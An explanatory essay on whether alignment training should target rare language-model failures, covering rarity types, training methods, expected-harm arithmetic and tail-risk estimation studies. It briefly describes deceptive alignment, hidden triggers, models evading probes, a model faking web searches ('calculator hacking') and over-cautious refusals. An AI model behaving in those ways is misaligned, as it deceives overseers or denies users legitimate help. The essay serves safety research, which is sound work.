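# Should alignment training target behaviours that a model rarely produces?

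## What counts as a rare behaviour and how training acts on it

In alignment training, developers try to get a language model to behave as they intend, which includes helping with ordinary requests, refusing dangerous ones and telling the truth. It follows pretraining, the much longer stage in which the model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Developers have limited examples, computing time and human judgement, and must divide them among all the things the model might do wrong. Some of these failures happen every day, while others would be very bad but occur once in a million responses or have never occurred.

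Developers and researchers disagree about how much of the training budget should go to rare behaviours. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that people send language models billions of queries a day. At that volume, a failure that testers see once in a million responses would happen thousands of times a day, though it looks negligible beside one they see once in fifty.

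It helps to be exact about what "once in a million" measures. A language model has no single answer to a question. Given a prompt (the input text), it computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole response as a product, one factor per token:

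P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses to a prompt. Models are usually built to give every token a probability above zero, so every response, however awful, has some chance of appearing. Dorman and colleagues describe alignment training as pushing undesirable responses towards the tails of this distribution, where they are unlikely but still possible.

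*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a prompt's *elicitation probability* for a bad behaviour as the chance that one sampled response to the prompt shows that behaviour.

### Three kinds of rarity

Suppose someone asks how long cooked chicken keeps in the fridge. The model nearly always answers three or four days, but once in a few hundred thousand samples it answers three weeks. This behaviour is *rare by sampling*. Its elicitation probability is tiny on an ordinary prompt, and it appears only because people ask often enough.

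Now suppose the model handles questions about medicine doses well, except when the user gives the dose in grains, an old apothecary's unit. It then gets the conversion wrong almost every time. Since hardly anyone uses grains, few people see the error. This behaviour is *rare by situation*, meaning that it is likely once a certain input appears, but that input is uncommon.

A *latent capability* is an ability that a model has but doesn't normally show. For example, a model may have learned about picking locks from its pretraining text but now refuse every request to teach it. The knowledge is still in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and further training or clever prompting could bring it out.

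A single failure rate does not show whether failures are rare by sampling or rare by situation. If D(x) is the share of all traffic that prompt x makes up, and p(x) is its elicitation probability, then the overall failure rate is the sum of D(x) × p(x) over all prompts. A rate of one in a million could mean that every prompt has an elicitation probability of one in a million, or that one prompt in a million fails every time and the others practically never do. A tester who draws a million prompts and reads one response to each should expect about one failure in either case. To find out which case it is, the tester has to send the failing prompt again, say a hundred times. A failure that was rare by sampling will almost certainly not recur, while one that was rare by situation will recur every time. Angell and colleagues make the same distinction when they separate two axes of safety evaluation,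 the inputs that elicit harm and the spread of outputs that any one input produces.

Latent capability is a harder case, because it may not show up in the sum at all. A model that could teach lock-picking but always declines scores zero, the same as a model that has never read about locks.

Each kind of rarity also depends on the actions of different people. Rarity by sampling disappears for any user willing to keep regenerating the response. Rarity by situation depends on D(x), which users determine, so one popular forum post can multiply the traffic on a bad prompt a thousandfold overnight with no change to the model. A latent capability stays hidden only until someone with access to the weights, or with the right prompt, chooses to elicit it. Many real cases are mixtures. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt built to get round a model's refusals) that works one time in fifty combines an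 uncommon input with a middling elicitation probability.

The lock-picking example depends on the difference between *capability*, what a model can do, and *propensity*, how often it does it when it could. Tests routinely conflate the two. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual propensity score reduces behaviour to a single number that depends on the mix of situations in the test and reflects ability as well as propensity whenever those situations vary in difficulty.

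Their own model makes a further difference precise. Psychometricians usually model success on a task as an S-shaped curve that rises with ability, so more ability never hurts. For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits that the task tolerates, a sets how sharply success drops off at the limits, σ is the S-shaped logistic function and A scales the peak to one. Success is highest between the limits and falls on either side. A model can fail by having so little caution that it teaches burglars, or so much that it turns away a tenant who has locked herself out. A developer who keeps reducing an already tiny failure rate, and tracks nothing else, can therefore make the model too cautious to do the task well without noticing.

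The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects providers to examine propensities as a source of risk alongside capabilities, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the code also requires providers to test with state-of-the-art elicitation, such as fine-tuning, tools and prompt engineering. This requirement is meant to prevent testers from concluding that a model lacks a capability when it has the capability but tends not to show it.

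### Which responses each training method touches

A model uses the same weights to produce every response, so an update meant to change one response also changes others. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how far these changes spread. Training methods also differ in which responses they use to calculate the update.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the model to imitate example responses. The loss, the number that training reduces, is the sum of −log P over the example's tokens, so each step makes the example more likely. Because probabilities sum to one, the total probability of all other responses to that prompt falls slightly, but the loss does not determine which ones become less likely. A harmful response that is not among the examples has no direct effect on training.

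*Reinforcement learning* (RL) works from the model's own attempts. In the loop that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, the model writes responses to a set of prompts, a second model (the reward model) scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the weights:

change in weights ∝ A × ∇ log π(response | prompt)

In RL, π is the *policy*, meaning the model as a distribution over responses. ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make a response more likely. The advantage, A, measures how much better than average the response scored. The update makes the response more probable if A is positive and less probable if A is negative. A response that the model did not write in this round has no term in the update, so a developer who wants RL to act directly on a one-in-a-million failure must either wait for it to occur or find a way to make it occur.

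*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities, each measured relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. In the basic version, the pairs are fixed before training begins, so a developer can write the rejected response by hand and train against something the model would almost never produce. Lambert notes that the loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, which shifts probability to responses outside the dataset.

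*On-policy* training uses outputs the current model has just sampled, while *off-policy* training uses outputs from another source, such as a human writer, another model or an old version of the same model. RL is mostly on-policy, SFT is mostly off-policy, and DPO can be either. *Definitions & Background*, a chapter of Lambert's book, explains that in the strict RL sense, on-policy data comes from exactly the current form of the model. People who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for any data from the same edition of the model. Even standard RL algorithms are often slightly off-policy, because they take several steps on one batch. By the last step, the batch comes from a slightly outdated model, and the algorithm has to reweight it to compensate.

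According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people who collect preference data generally assume that on-policy data is best. This assumption suits common faults better than behaviours that rarely appear in samples, because a fresh batch of the model's own responses will almost never contain the rare behaviour the developer is worried about.

### What the effort consists of

Targeting a rare behaviour takes compute and data. At an elicitation probability of one in a million, a developer who samples blindly needs about a million responses, on average, to see one failure. Somebody also has to find or write prompts that bring the behaviour out. This is done through *red-teaming*, a deliberate search by people or models for inputs that make a model misbehave.

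Rare behaviours are hard to label, even with an accurate automatic judge. If a million responses contain one true failure, a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless response in a thousand will return about a thousand false alarms, which someone then has to read.

Training against rare bad outputs also tends to make a model less useful in ordinary conversations. Standard RL optimizes average reward, which a one-in-a-million event barely changes. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) note in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that methods focused on making bad outputs less likely typically lose some average performance. That loss affects every conversation, including the vast majority where nothing would have gone wrong.

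The remaining drawback is lost information. An odd response in testing may be the only visible sign of a wider fault, and training on that response can remove the sign but leave the fault. Training against a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, carries the same risk, because the model may end up with harmful states that the probe no longer detects. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) refers to this risk in its title.

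### Where people stand

Some researchers want developers to search for rare failures and train on them. Jones and colleagues forecast such failures so that developers can patch them before they appear in large deployments. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) describe the standard method, *adversarial training*, as finding an input on which the model does badly and then training on it. They propose instead estimating the total probability of all inputs that lead to bad behaviour, including those nobody has found. Zhao and colleagues keep RL but add a learned sampler that steers towards low-reward responses and an extra loss that makes those responses less likely. Searching for rare failures and training on them targets the failures people fear most, but the list of possible failures is endless, and a search covers only the places where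 someone thought to look.

Others would put their effort into broad training and rely on it to generalize. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has moved from a list of standalone principles to a document that explains its reasons, on the theory that a model must generalize from broad principles to show judgement in novel situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports on the company's work on this approach. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* generally prefers values and judgement to rules, but says that clear rules make most sense where errors would be severe, and severe errors are what make rare behaviours worth arguing about. *Broadening the training set for alignment* takes an intermediate position. It proposes training on a wider range of strange decisions, so that fewer of the important ones are wholly new to the model. In one example, an agent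 realises that it could probably influence the people around it to make the world run in ways they would like better, and has to decide whether to do so.

A third group would rather the model never acquired the dangerous capability. *Filtering* means removing the relevant documents before pretraining, and *Deep Ignorance* (2025) makes the case for it in models whose weights anyone can download and retrain. Filtering is already used in biology, where the developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, left out the viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi among them), as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) recounts. If filtering works, the model has no latent capability to bring out. But filters make mistakes, are expensive to run on large datasets and can lower the quality of the data, and the *International AI Safety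 Report 2026* (2026) judges the method better suited to broad domains of knowledge than to narrow behaviours. It is much less clear what one would delete to prevent flattery than to remove knowledge of virology. Filtering can also remove knowledge that has good uses as well as bad ones. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) concedes this problem but still calls filtering the safer option, because safeguards added after pretraining are currently weak.

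The last option is to leave the rare behaviour in the model and use classifiers to screen prompts and responses, with people monitoring the logs. This requires no further training of the model, leaves ordinary responses unchanged unless the filter blocks one by mistake, and preserves the warning signs. But it does not work for a model whose weights are public, because whoever runs the model can switch the filter off.

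Developers can combine all of these approaches, so the argument is mostly about where to put additional effort. Much of it depends on whether a developer can safely wait for a failure and then fix it. In *Low stakes alignment*, alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes when waiting is fine. He calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour counts, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. The developer can then train on failures as they occur, without anticipating them, and the total loss stays small. His formal target is a total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned model, of order ρk√T, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss any one decision can cause and k is the delay, in decisions, before retraining takes effect. The proof needs assumptions that neural networks do not meet,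 and he argues only heuristically that something similar holds for them.

Averaged over T decisions, that loss approaches zero as T grows, which is acceptable for errors such as clumsy refusals or wrong advice about chicken. But the whole expression scales with ρk, the damage a model can do before anyone retrains it. If one response can do irreversible harm on a large scale, the bound allows a loss as large as everything at stake, and waiting for the first example before training against the behaviour is too late.

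## How much harm rare failures can do and how their frequency is estimated

Whether a developer can afford to wait for a failure depends on how often it will happen and how much damage it will do. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply:

expected harm = p × n × h

Here p is the chance that one query produces the failure, n is the number of queries and h is the harm from one failure. If p is one in a million and people send a million queries, the expected number of failures is 1.

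That figure is an average, and people easily mistake it for a probability. If each query fails or succeeds independently of the rest, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With the same numbers, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. There are no failures in the other 37% of cases, but the average is still one because about a quarter of cases have two or more. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues treat the chance of at least one failure as roughly np, which is the expected number of failures. That works when np is far below one, but when np is 5 it gives a probability of 500%.

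The number a developer should care about depends on the harm. Bad advice about chicken does more harm with each person who receives it, so the expected number of failures matters. Most of the harm from instructions for making a pathogen comes from the first capable and malicious person to get them, so the chance of at least one failure matters more.

The second formula suits failures that are rare by sampling, because those are close to independent. Failures that are rare by situation come in clumps. For example, users may not ask about doses in grains for months, until a course on the history of nursing sets an exercise on them and forty students get wrong conversions in one afternoon. For the same expected number of failures, clumping makes it more likely that a month has none, but increases the average number in months that have any.

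If a team reads a million randomly sampled responses and finds no failures, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about three in a million. These models produce so many responses that even a rate below that could mean many failures.

### Dividing effort between a common fault and a rare one

Suppose a model will answer a billion queries, and its developer has time to work on one of two faults. The figures are invented.

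| | Behaviour A | Behaviour B |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| Expected failures | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| Harm per failure | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Reduction from training | one half | one tenth |
| Harm avoided | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Preventing a tenth of type B failures avoids twice as much harm as preventing half of type A failures, even though the first prevents one failure and the second prevents half a million.

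But this assumes that the two reductions take equal effort. If cutting B by a tenth takes three times as much effort as halving A, each unit of effort avoids about 333,000 units of harm when devoted to B and 500,000 when devoted to A. If the effort is equal, the developer should prefer reducing B to halving A only if training can cut B by more than 5%. The developer should therefore compare the two by expected harm multiplied by the fraction of it that one more unit of effort removes, not by rarity or severity alone. That fraction usually shrinks as the easiest improvements are made.

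The inputs for B are also much less certain. A tester who reads 100,000 responses will see about a hundred cases of A, enough to estimate its rate to within about 20%. The same sample will almost certainly contain no cases of B. If the developer's guess at B's rate could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, the benefit of working on B could be anywhere from 100,000 to 10 million units, and at the low end of that range, working on A is much more beneficial. The figure for harm is usually a guess too, so a better estimate of the rate removes only one of these uncertainties, though it's the one that researchers have made progress on.

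### Failures that must not happen even once

Expected harm treats a catastrophe as a failure with a very large h, so enough small improvements elsewhere can outweigh it. Paul Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. It scores a learning algorithm separately on the probability of a catastrophe and on the reward the algorithm earns if there isn't one, so a higher reward can't offset a higher probability of catastrophe.

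In his model, an agent goes through a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of what the agent observed and did. During training, developers can ask an oracle, such as a human quality analyst, whether a transcript is catastrophic. They can show the oracle invented transcripts, so they can start before the agent has acted in the world. The oracle should flag a transcript only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation plausible enough that people could reasonably expect the agent to handle it.

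With unlimited access to the oracle, one could run the agent in every possible environment, add any catastrophic transcript to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none turned up. Christiano argues that this converges for a competent learner, but the search is exponential, so nobody could carry it out. He proposes adversarial training as a tractable substitute. A second model acts as the environment and receives a reward of +1 whenever it provokes a catastrophe, and the agent proceeds to a real episode once the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row. The hope is that if the adversary can't cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. Christiano says the approach has serious problems and doubts it can work on its own.

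This reasoning is not much help in setting a budget, because it gives no way to rank two catastrophes or decide when to stop. A model that gives every response some probability also can't guarantee that a failure will never happen, so someone has to choose a tolerable chance. Suppose a developer will accept a 1% chance of one catastrophe over three years at a billion queries a day. That is about a trillion queries, so the rate per query has to stay below roughly one in 100 trillion. The developer could not confirm a rate that low by running test queries and counting failures.

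### Asking the same question ten thousand times

Angell and colleagues gave 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak, to five open-weight models that had already had safety training. They sampled 10,000 responses to each request. An automated judge scored each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one response | Requests with at least one, 10,000 responses |
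|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look about equally safe in the middle column, which is roughly what a standard evaluation would report, but they differ more under repeated sampling. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie when each request is sampled once, but after all the samples Llama has given at least one harmful answer to noticeably more requests.

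However, the comparison changes both the number of responses and how they are generated. The single response comes from greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, while the 10,000 come from random sampling. Part of the rise may therefore come from the switch to random sampling rather than from repetition.

The 74% figure includes any request that Llama complied with at least once in 10,000 attempts. A request with only a one in 10,000 chance of success per attempt would be included 63% of the time. For most of these requests, someone willing to try thousands of times would probably get Llama to comply at least once, but the figure doesn't mean that Llama complies often.

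Because the bar is low, the judge's errors matter. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, about 63% of requests would show at least one "harmful" answer even from a completely safe model. The table allows a partial check. If false alarms were equally likely on every request, the 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B would mean they occur in at most about one response in 50,000, which is too few to explain most of Llama's 74%. But a judge may well make more mistakes on one model's style of refusal than on another's, and Angell and colleagues list judge error among their limitations.

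Much of the benchmark tests failures with low h by the standards of this debate, such as helping someone write a phishing email or make another person feel inferior because of their gender. Helping with these requests is bad, but anyone can find such material elsewhere, and a failure is far less harmful than behaviour B. The experiment is strong evidence that small, non-zero failure rates are common after safety training, but it provides little evidence about whether failures with enormous h have similar rates.

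### Importance sampling

Sampling ten thousand responses per request takes a lot of compute and still can't measure a rate of one in a million. *Importance sampling* can estimate such rates with fewer samples by drawing them from a different model, in which the failure is common, and then correcting for the difference between the two models.

Suppose the model under test gives a particular harmful response with probability one in a million, while an unsafe version of it gives the same response with probability one in a hundred. Each time the response appears in samples from the unsafe version, it counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure, because it was 10,000 times likelier there. A thousand samples from the unsafe version will contain about ten such responses. Ten times 1/10,000, divided by a thousand samples, gives one in a million, which is the right answer from a thousand samples instead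 of several million. In general, for k samples from the unsafe version,

estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ [P_target(response) / P_unsafe(response)] × harmful

where "harmful" is 1 if the judge flags the response and 0 otherwise.

Angell and colleagues make the unsafe version by *steering*. They record the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, subtract one average from the other, and add the resulting vector to the model's activity as it generates text. Stronger steering produces more harmful responses, but if the steered model differs too much from the original, the correction factors vary so much that a few samples dominate the estimate. To limit the difference, they blend the steered model's token probabilities with the original's and use the steered model only for the opening tokens, after which the original takes over. They choose the settings with an automated search on a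 tenth of the requests.

With 1,000 samples per request, the method mostly matches the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. Across all the tests, it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. The largest reductions include those for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making things up), each tested on 20 leading but harmless questions. The comparison leaves out requests for which ordinary sampling found no harmful response. The method also produces estimates as small as five in a trillion for some requests, but nobody has checked those by counting harmful responses.

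The method needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. It can also underestimate how often a failure occurs. If the original model's rare mistake is the answer that chicken keeps for three weeks, but the steered version nearly always gives two months, a modest sample will probably contain no "three weeks" and the estimate will be too low.

Another technique uses the unsafe version without reweighting. The tester blends the two models' scores for each token in varying proportions, measures the failure rate at blends where failures are common, and extrapolates the trend to the original model alone. This saves samples if the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line all the way to the original model. Some tests have shown this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed. The technique has the same weakness when the two models' failures are worded differently.

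Because their estimates take little computation, Angell and colleagues could test how rewording a request changes its failure rate. They had another model, Grok-3, write 25 ordinary rewordings of nearly every request. Phi-4's estimated failure rate on a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but its rate on the worst rewording was 19%. So a failure that looks rare when one wording is sampled many times can be common under another wording, and the two may differ by only a verb. A developer who measures only the first wording and trains the model to refuse it may be working on the wrong prompt.

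### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

If prompts differ this much, the worst prompt in a deployment of 100,000 will usually be worse than the worst in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues try to predict how much worse. Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to guess the height of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of records. It goes as follows:

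1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in the test set.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p and spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test prompts score at least that high.
4. Fit a straight line through those ten points, log(share) = aψ + b, where a is negative.
5. For a deployment of n prompts, find the score that only one prompt in n should exceed. Setting the share to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
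6. Convert that score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 and the tenth-worst has one in a million. The tenth-worst of 1,000 prompts approximates the worst of 100, so a tenfold rise in the number of prompts has shrunk the logarithm of this probability by a third in magnitude. If the pattern holds, the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%. A deployment a hundred times larger than the test is therefore forecast to include a worrying prompt, even though the test contained none.

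Step 4 uses a straight line because Jones and colleagues expect the largest values to follow a Gumbel distribution. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three standard shapes, and the Gumbel is the one whose tail is straight on this kind of plot. They expect the Gumbel shape partly by analogy with the way language models improve with more computing power. This is reasonable but unproven, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its predictions are.

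The main test of the forecasting method used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 generated prompts for each. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst prompt's elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test and deployment size, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so this one tends to overestimate the risk, which is safer than underestimating it.

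The average error over all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the forecasts that missed were off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. In most of these cases, both the forecast and the true probability must have been tiny, because the average error in the probability itself stayed below 0.02. But a developer with a single forecast cannot tell whether it is one of the large misses.

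In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues measured how often a model produced one fixed sentence or a keyword in it, because a model's probability for a fixed sentence takes a single calculation. Some of these sentences contain widely known information, and one amounts to a warning about mixing household cleaners. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so the rate for one sentence understates how often the model gives the information. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole responses and looked for the keyword anywhere. The forecasts in that check were right 75% of the time about when the worst prompt's rate would pass one half.

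The larger assumption is that deployment resembles the test. In all these experiments, the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts came from the same generator, and the deployment set was at most a thousand times larger. Real users change what they ask once they learn what a model can do, and people trying to break it change fastest. The forecast applies only to more prompts of the same kind, so it doesn't cover the new prompts people might try after reading a forum post on how to break the model.

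One of their experiments tested whether the forecasts could help a red team allocate a fixed budget. The team could generate many prompts with a cheap model or a few with an expensive one, and the forecasts were used to predict which option would find the worse failure. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of a hundred, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. That is about what one would expect from estimates accurate to within a factor of ten.

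### Training against the estimate

Wu and Hilton studied much smaller models and much lower rates. They fed prompts of randomly drawn tokens to language models with one, two and four layers, and asked how often a given token would be the model's top choice. To measure the true rates, they ran about four billion prompts for each combination of model and prompt type. They picked target tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs, too few to estimate such rates by ordinary sampling.

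Two of their methods also use importance sampling, but over prompts instead of responses. The other two don't search for bad prompts. The more interesting of the two records the model's last internal vector on each random prompt and splits it into two uncorrelated parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real vectors into about four billion synthetic ones, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works only to the extent that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

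Importance sampling performed better, but Wu and Hilton remain more interested in the other approach because of how it could be used in training. A developer who can estimate how often a model fails can train the model to lower that estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because it still depends on finding prompts that cause failures. An estimate that doesn't require such prompts could be used to train against failures that nobody is able to find.

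A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that no feasible search will find an input that produces a chosen output, yet we can estimate how often that output should occur by treating the function as random. A model with a hidden trigger might similarly fail on inputs that no feasible search would find, even though the frequency of those failures could be estimated. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* discusses deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it believes it is in training, as an especially dangerous case in which adversarial training might fail.

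Wu and Hilton propose this kind of training but don't carry it out. Training lowers the estimate by whatever route is easiest, and one route is to make the estimate wrong. In their method, for instance, a model could learn to make the two parts of its internal vector depend on each other in a way that the pairing doesn't capture. The estimated rate would then fall while the true rate stayed the same. The Alignment Research Center, where they did this work, recognises the problem. Its plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* is to build an estimator that stays accurate when models are trained against it, and then train until the estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small. So far the evidence covers only single tokens from tiny models, and a filter could block those without this training.

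### Estimating tails from the outside

People without access to a model's weights can still estimate how often rare failures occur if the failures come in degrees. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues study how often a model's response becomes absurdly long or gets stuck repeating itself. They generate prompts by turning random numbers into strings of tokens, keep the tenth that produce the longest responses, make small changes to those prompts, and repeat the selection and changes.

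In their run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, the cut-off for the longest tenth of responses was 878 tokens in the first round, 1,719 in the second and 8,118 in the third. In the last set, about a third of responses reached the target of 20,000 tokens. Multiplying 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 0.335 gives a rate of about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 calls to the model, and the same number of ordinary samples would have contained about one such response.

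The method depends on near misses, such as a response of 8,000 tokens when the search is looking for one of 20,000. For many of the failures people fear most, it isn't obvious what the intermediate steps would be, and without them the search can't make progress. The prompts are also very different from those real users write. When Eshra and colleagues switched the small model that supplies the tokens, some estimates changed by a factor of up to a hundred, and they say the figures are not estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

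### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI start instead from real traffic. They take conversations that users had with an existing model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model then writes the next response, and an automated grader checks it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad responses is their forecast, which they check after release by running the same grader on real traffic. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use.

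This avoids two weaknesses of the other methods, because real people sent the prompts and the conversations contain little to suggest a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify evaluations, it flagged nearly all of the traditional tests but only about 5% of the real conversations and about 5% of the simulated ones.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is good by the standards of this field. When the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

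However, for GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model scored about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially. The second result is encouraging because developers need warning of such changes, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

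Williams and colleagues made their largest error in predicting what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Most of the large errors came from differences between the test system and the live one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked had a relatively small effect, at least between one GPT-5 model and the next.

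Even a perfect simulation can't reliably measure behaviours below a certain frequency, which OpenAI puts at about one in 200,000 messages for its experiments. Behaviour A from the example above is easily common enough to measure. Behaviour B is 500 times too rare, and a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 1% chance of containing a single case. Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample towards risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, which is importance sampling again. They add that this won't help if a new ability creates a danger that old conversations never touch on. OpenAI still relies on red-teaming for such failures.

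### From a frequency to a training decision

All of this work measures how often models fail, but the allocation between A and B depended on how much of each fault a unit of effort would remove. The results from Angell and colleagues don't show this. Olmo-3-7B leaks on far fewer requests than Llama-3.1-8B at a similar size, but the two models differ in their pretraining data, safety training and much else, and nobody measured how much effort the difference took. A leftover failure rate is equally compatible with a developer who never tried to remove it and one who tried hard and failed. Distinguishing these cases requires training on the rare behaviour, for instance by sampling bad outputs on purpose, and then measuring the rate again.

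Measuring the failure rate again after training is hard. To detect a 10% fall by counting failures, a tester needs roughly 760 failures before training and nearly as many after it. For behaviour B, that means sampling about 76 billion responses each time. Importance sampling would require far fewer, but training changes the model, so the tester has to build and tune the unsafe version again. If the new unsafe version is worse at producing the failures that remain, the estimated failure rate can fall even though the model is no safer.

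## Why reinforcement learning slows down as a behaviour becomes rare

How much of a fault each extra unit of effort removes depends on the training method. For reinforcement learning, the update rule implies, roughly, that this amount shrinks as the fault becomes rarer, which is discouraging for anyone who wants to train away rare failures by sampling.

Suppose a model can respond to a prompt with one of a few behaviours, and training adjusts a separate score, θ, for each. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Geodesic, a research group that studies how a model's state before RL affects what RL teaches it, derives the average change in one behaviour's score:

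average change in θ_i ∝ π_i × (r_i − r̄)

Here π_i is the probability of behaviour i, r_i is its reward and r̄ is the model's average reward, so the bracket is the advantage. The factor π_i appears because a response affects the update only when the model samples it. Suppose that, when asked how long cooked chicken keeps, the model answers "ten days" one time in ten and "three weeks" one time in 100,000. If both answers get the same low reward, training pushes "ten days" down 10,000 times as hard, on average, as "three weeks".

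In most batches, training has no direct effect on "three weeks". Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses, often 8 or 16, to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) shows mathematically that under GRPO, the score of a behaviour missing from the group doesn't change.

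The probability of "three weeks" can still change, because probabilities sum to one. It falls slightly when training raises the score of the correct answer, but rises when training lowers the score of "ten days", because the lost probability spreads over every other answer. Training may also generalize: the model uses the same weights for both wrong answers, so learning not to say "ten days" may make "three weeks" less likely too.

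### An equation from population genetics

Reflection, the company that makes the open-weight model Beam, wanted to predict which behaviours RL would make more common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an equation that the company adapted from population genetics, where similar equations describe how a gene spreads. If a behaviour makes up a share π of the samples, its log-odds, L = log(π/(1 − π)), change at a rate of about

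dL/dt ≈ 2κηgπ(1 − π)

Here t is training time in batches, and g is the behaviour's reward advantage over the alternatives, measured in within-group standard deviations. The product κη is a constant that reflects how fast a model learns under a given training recipe.

The equation follows from the same product of probability and advantage. The behaviour's average advantage is g(1 − π), because the group average includes the behaviour, and the alternatives' average advantage is −gπ. Multiplying each by its share of the samples gives a rise of gπ(1 − π) for the behaviour and an equal fall for the alternatives, which together produce the factor of 2. The behaviour becomes more common if g is positive, becomes less common if g is negative, and stays about as common as it was after supervised fine-tuning if g is near zero.

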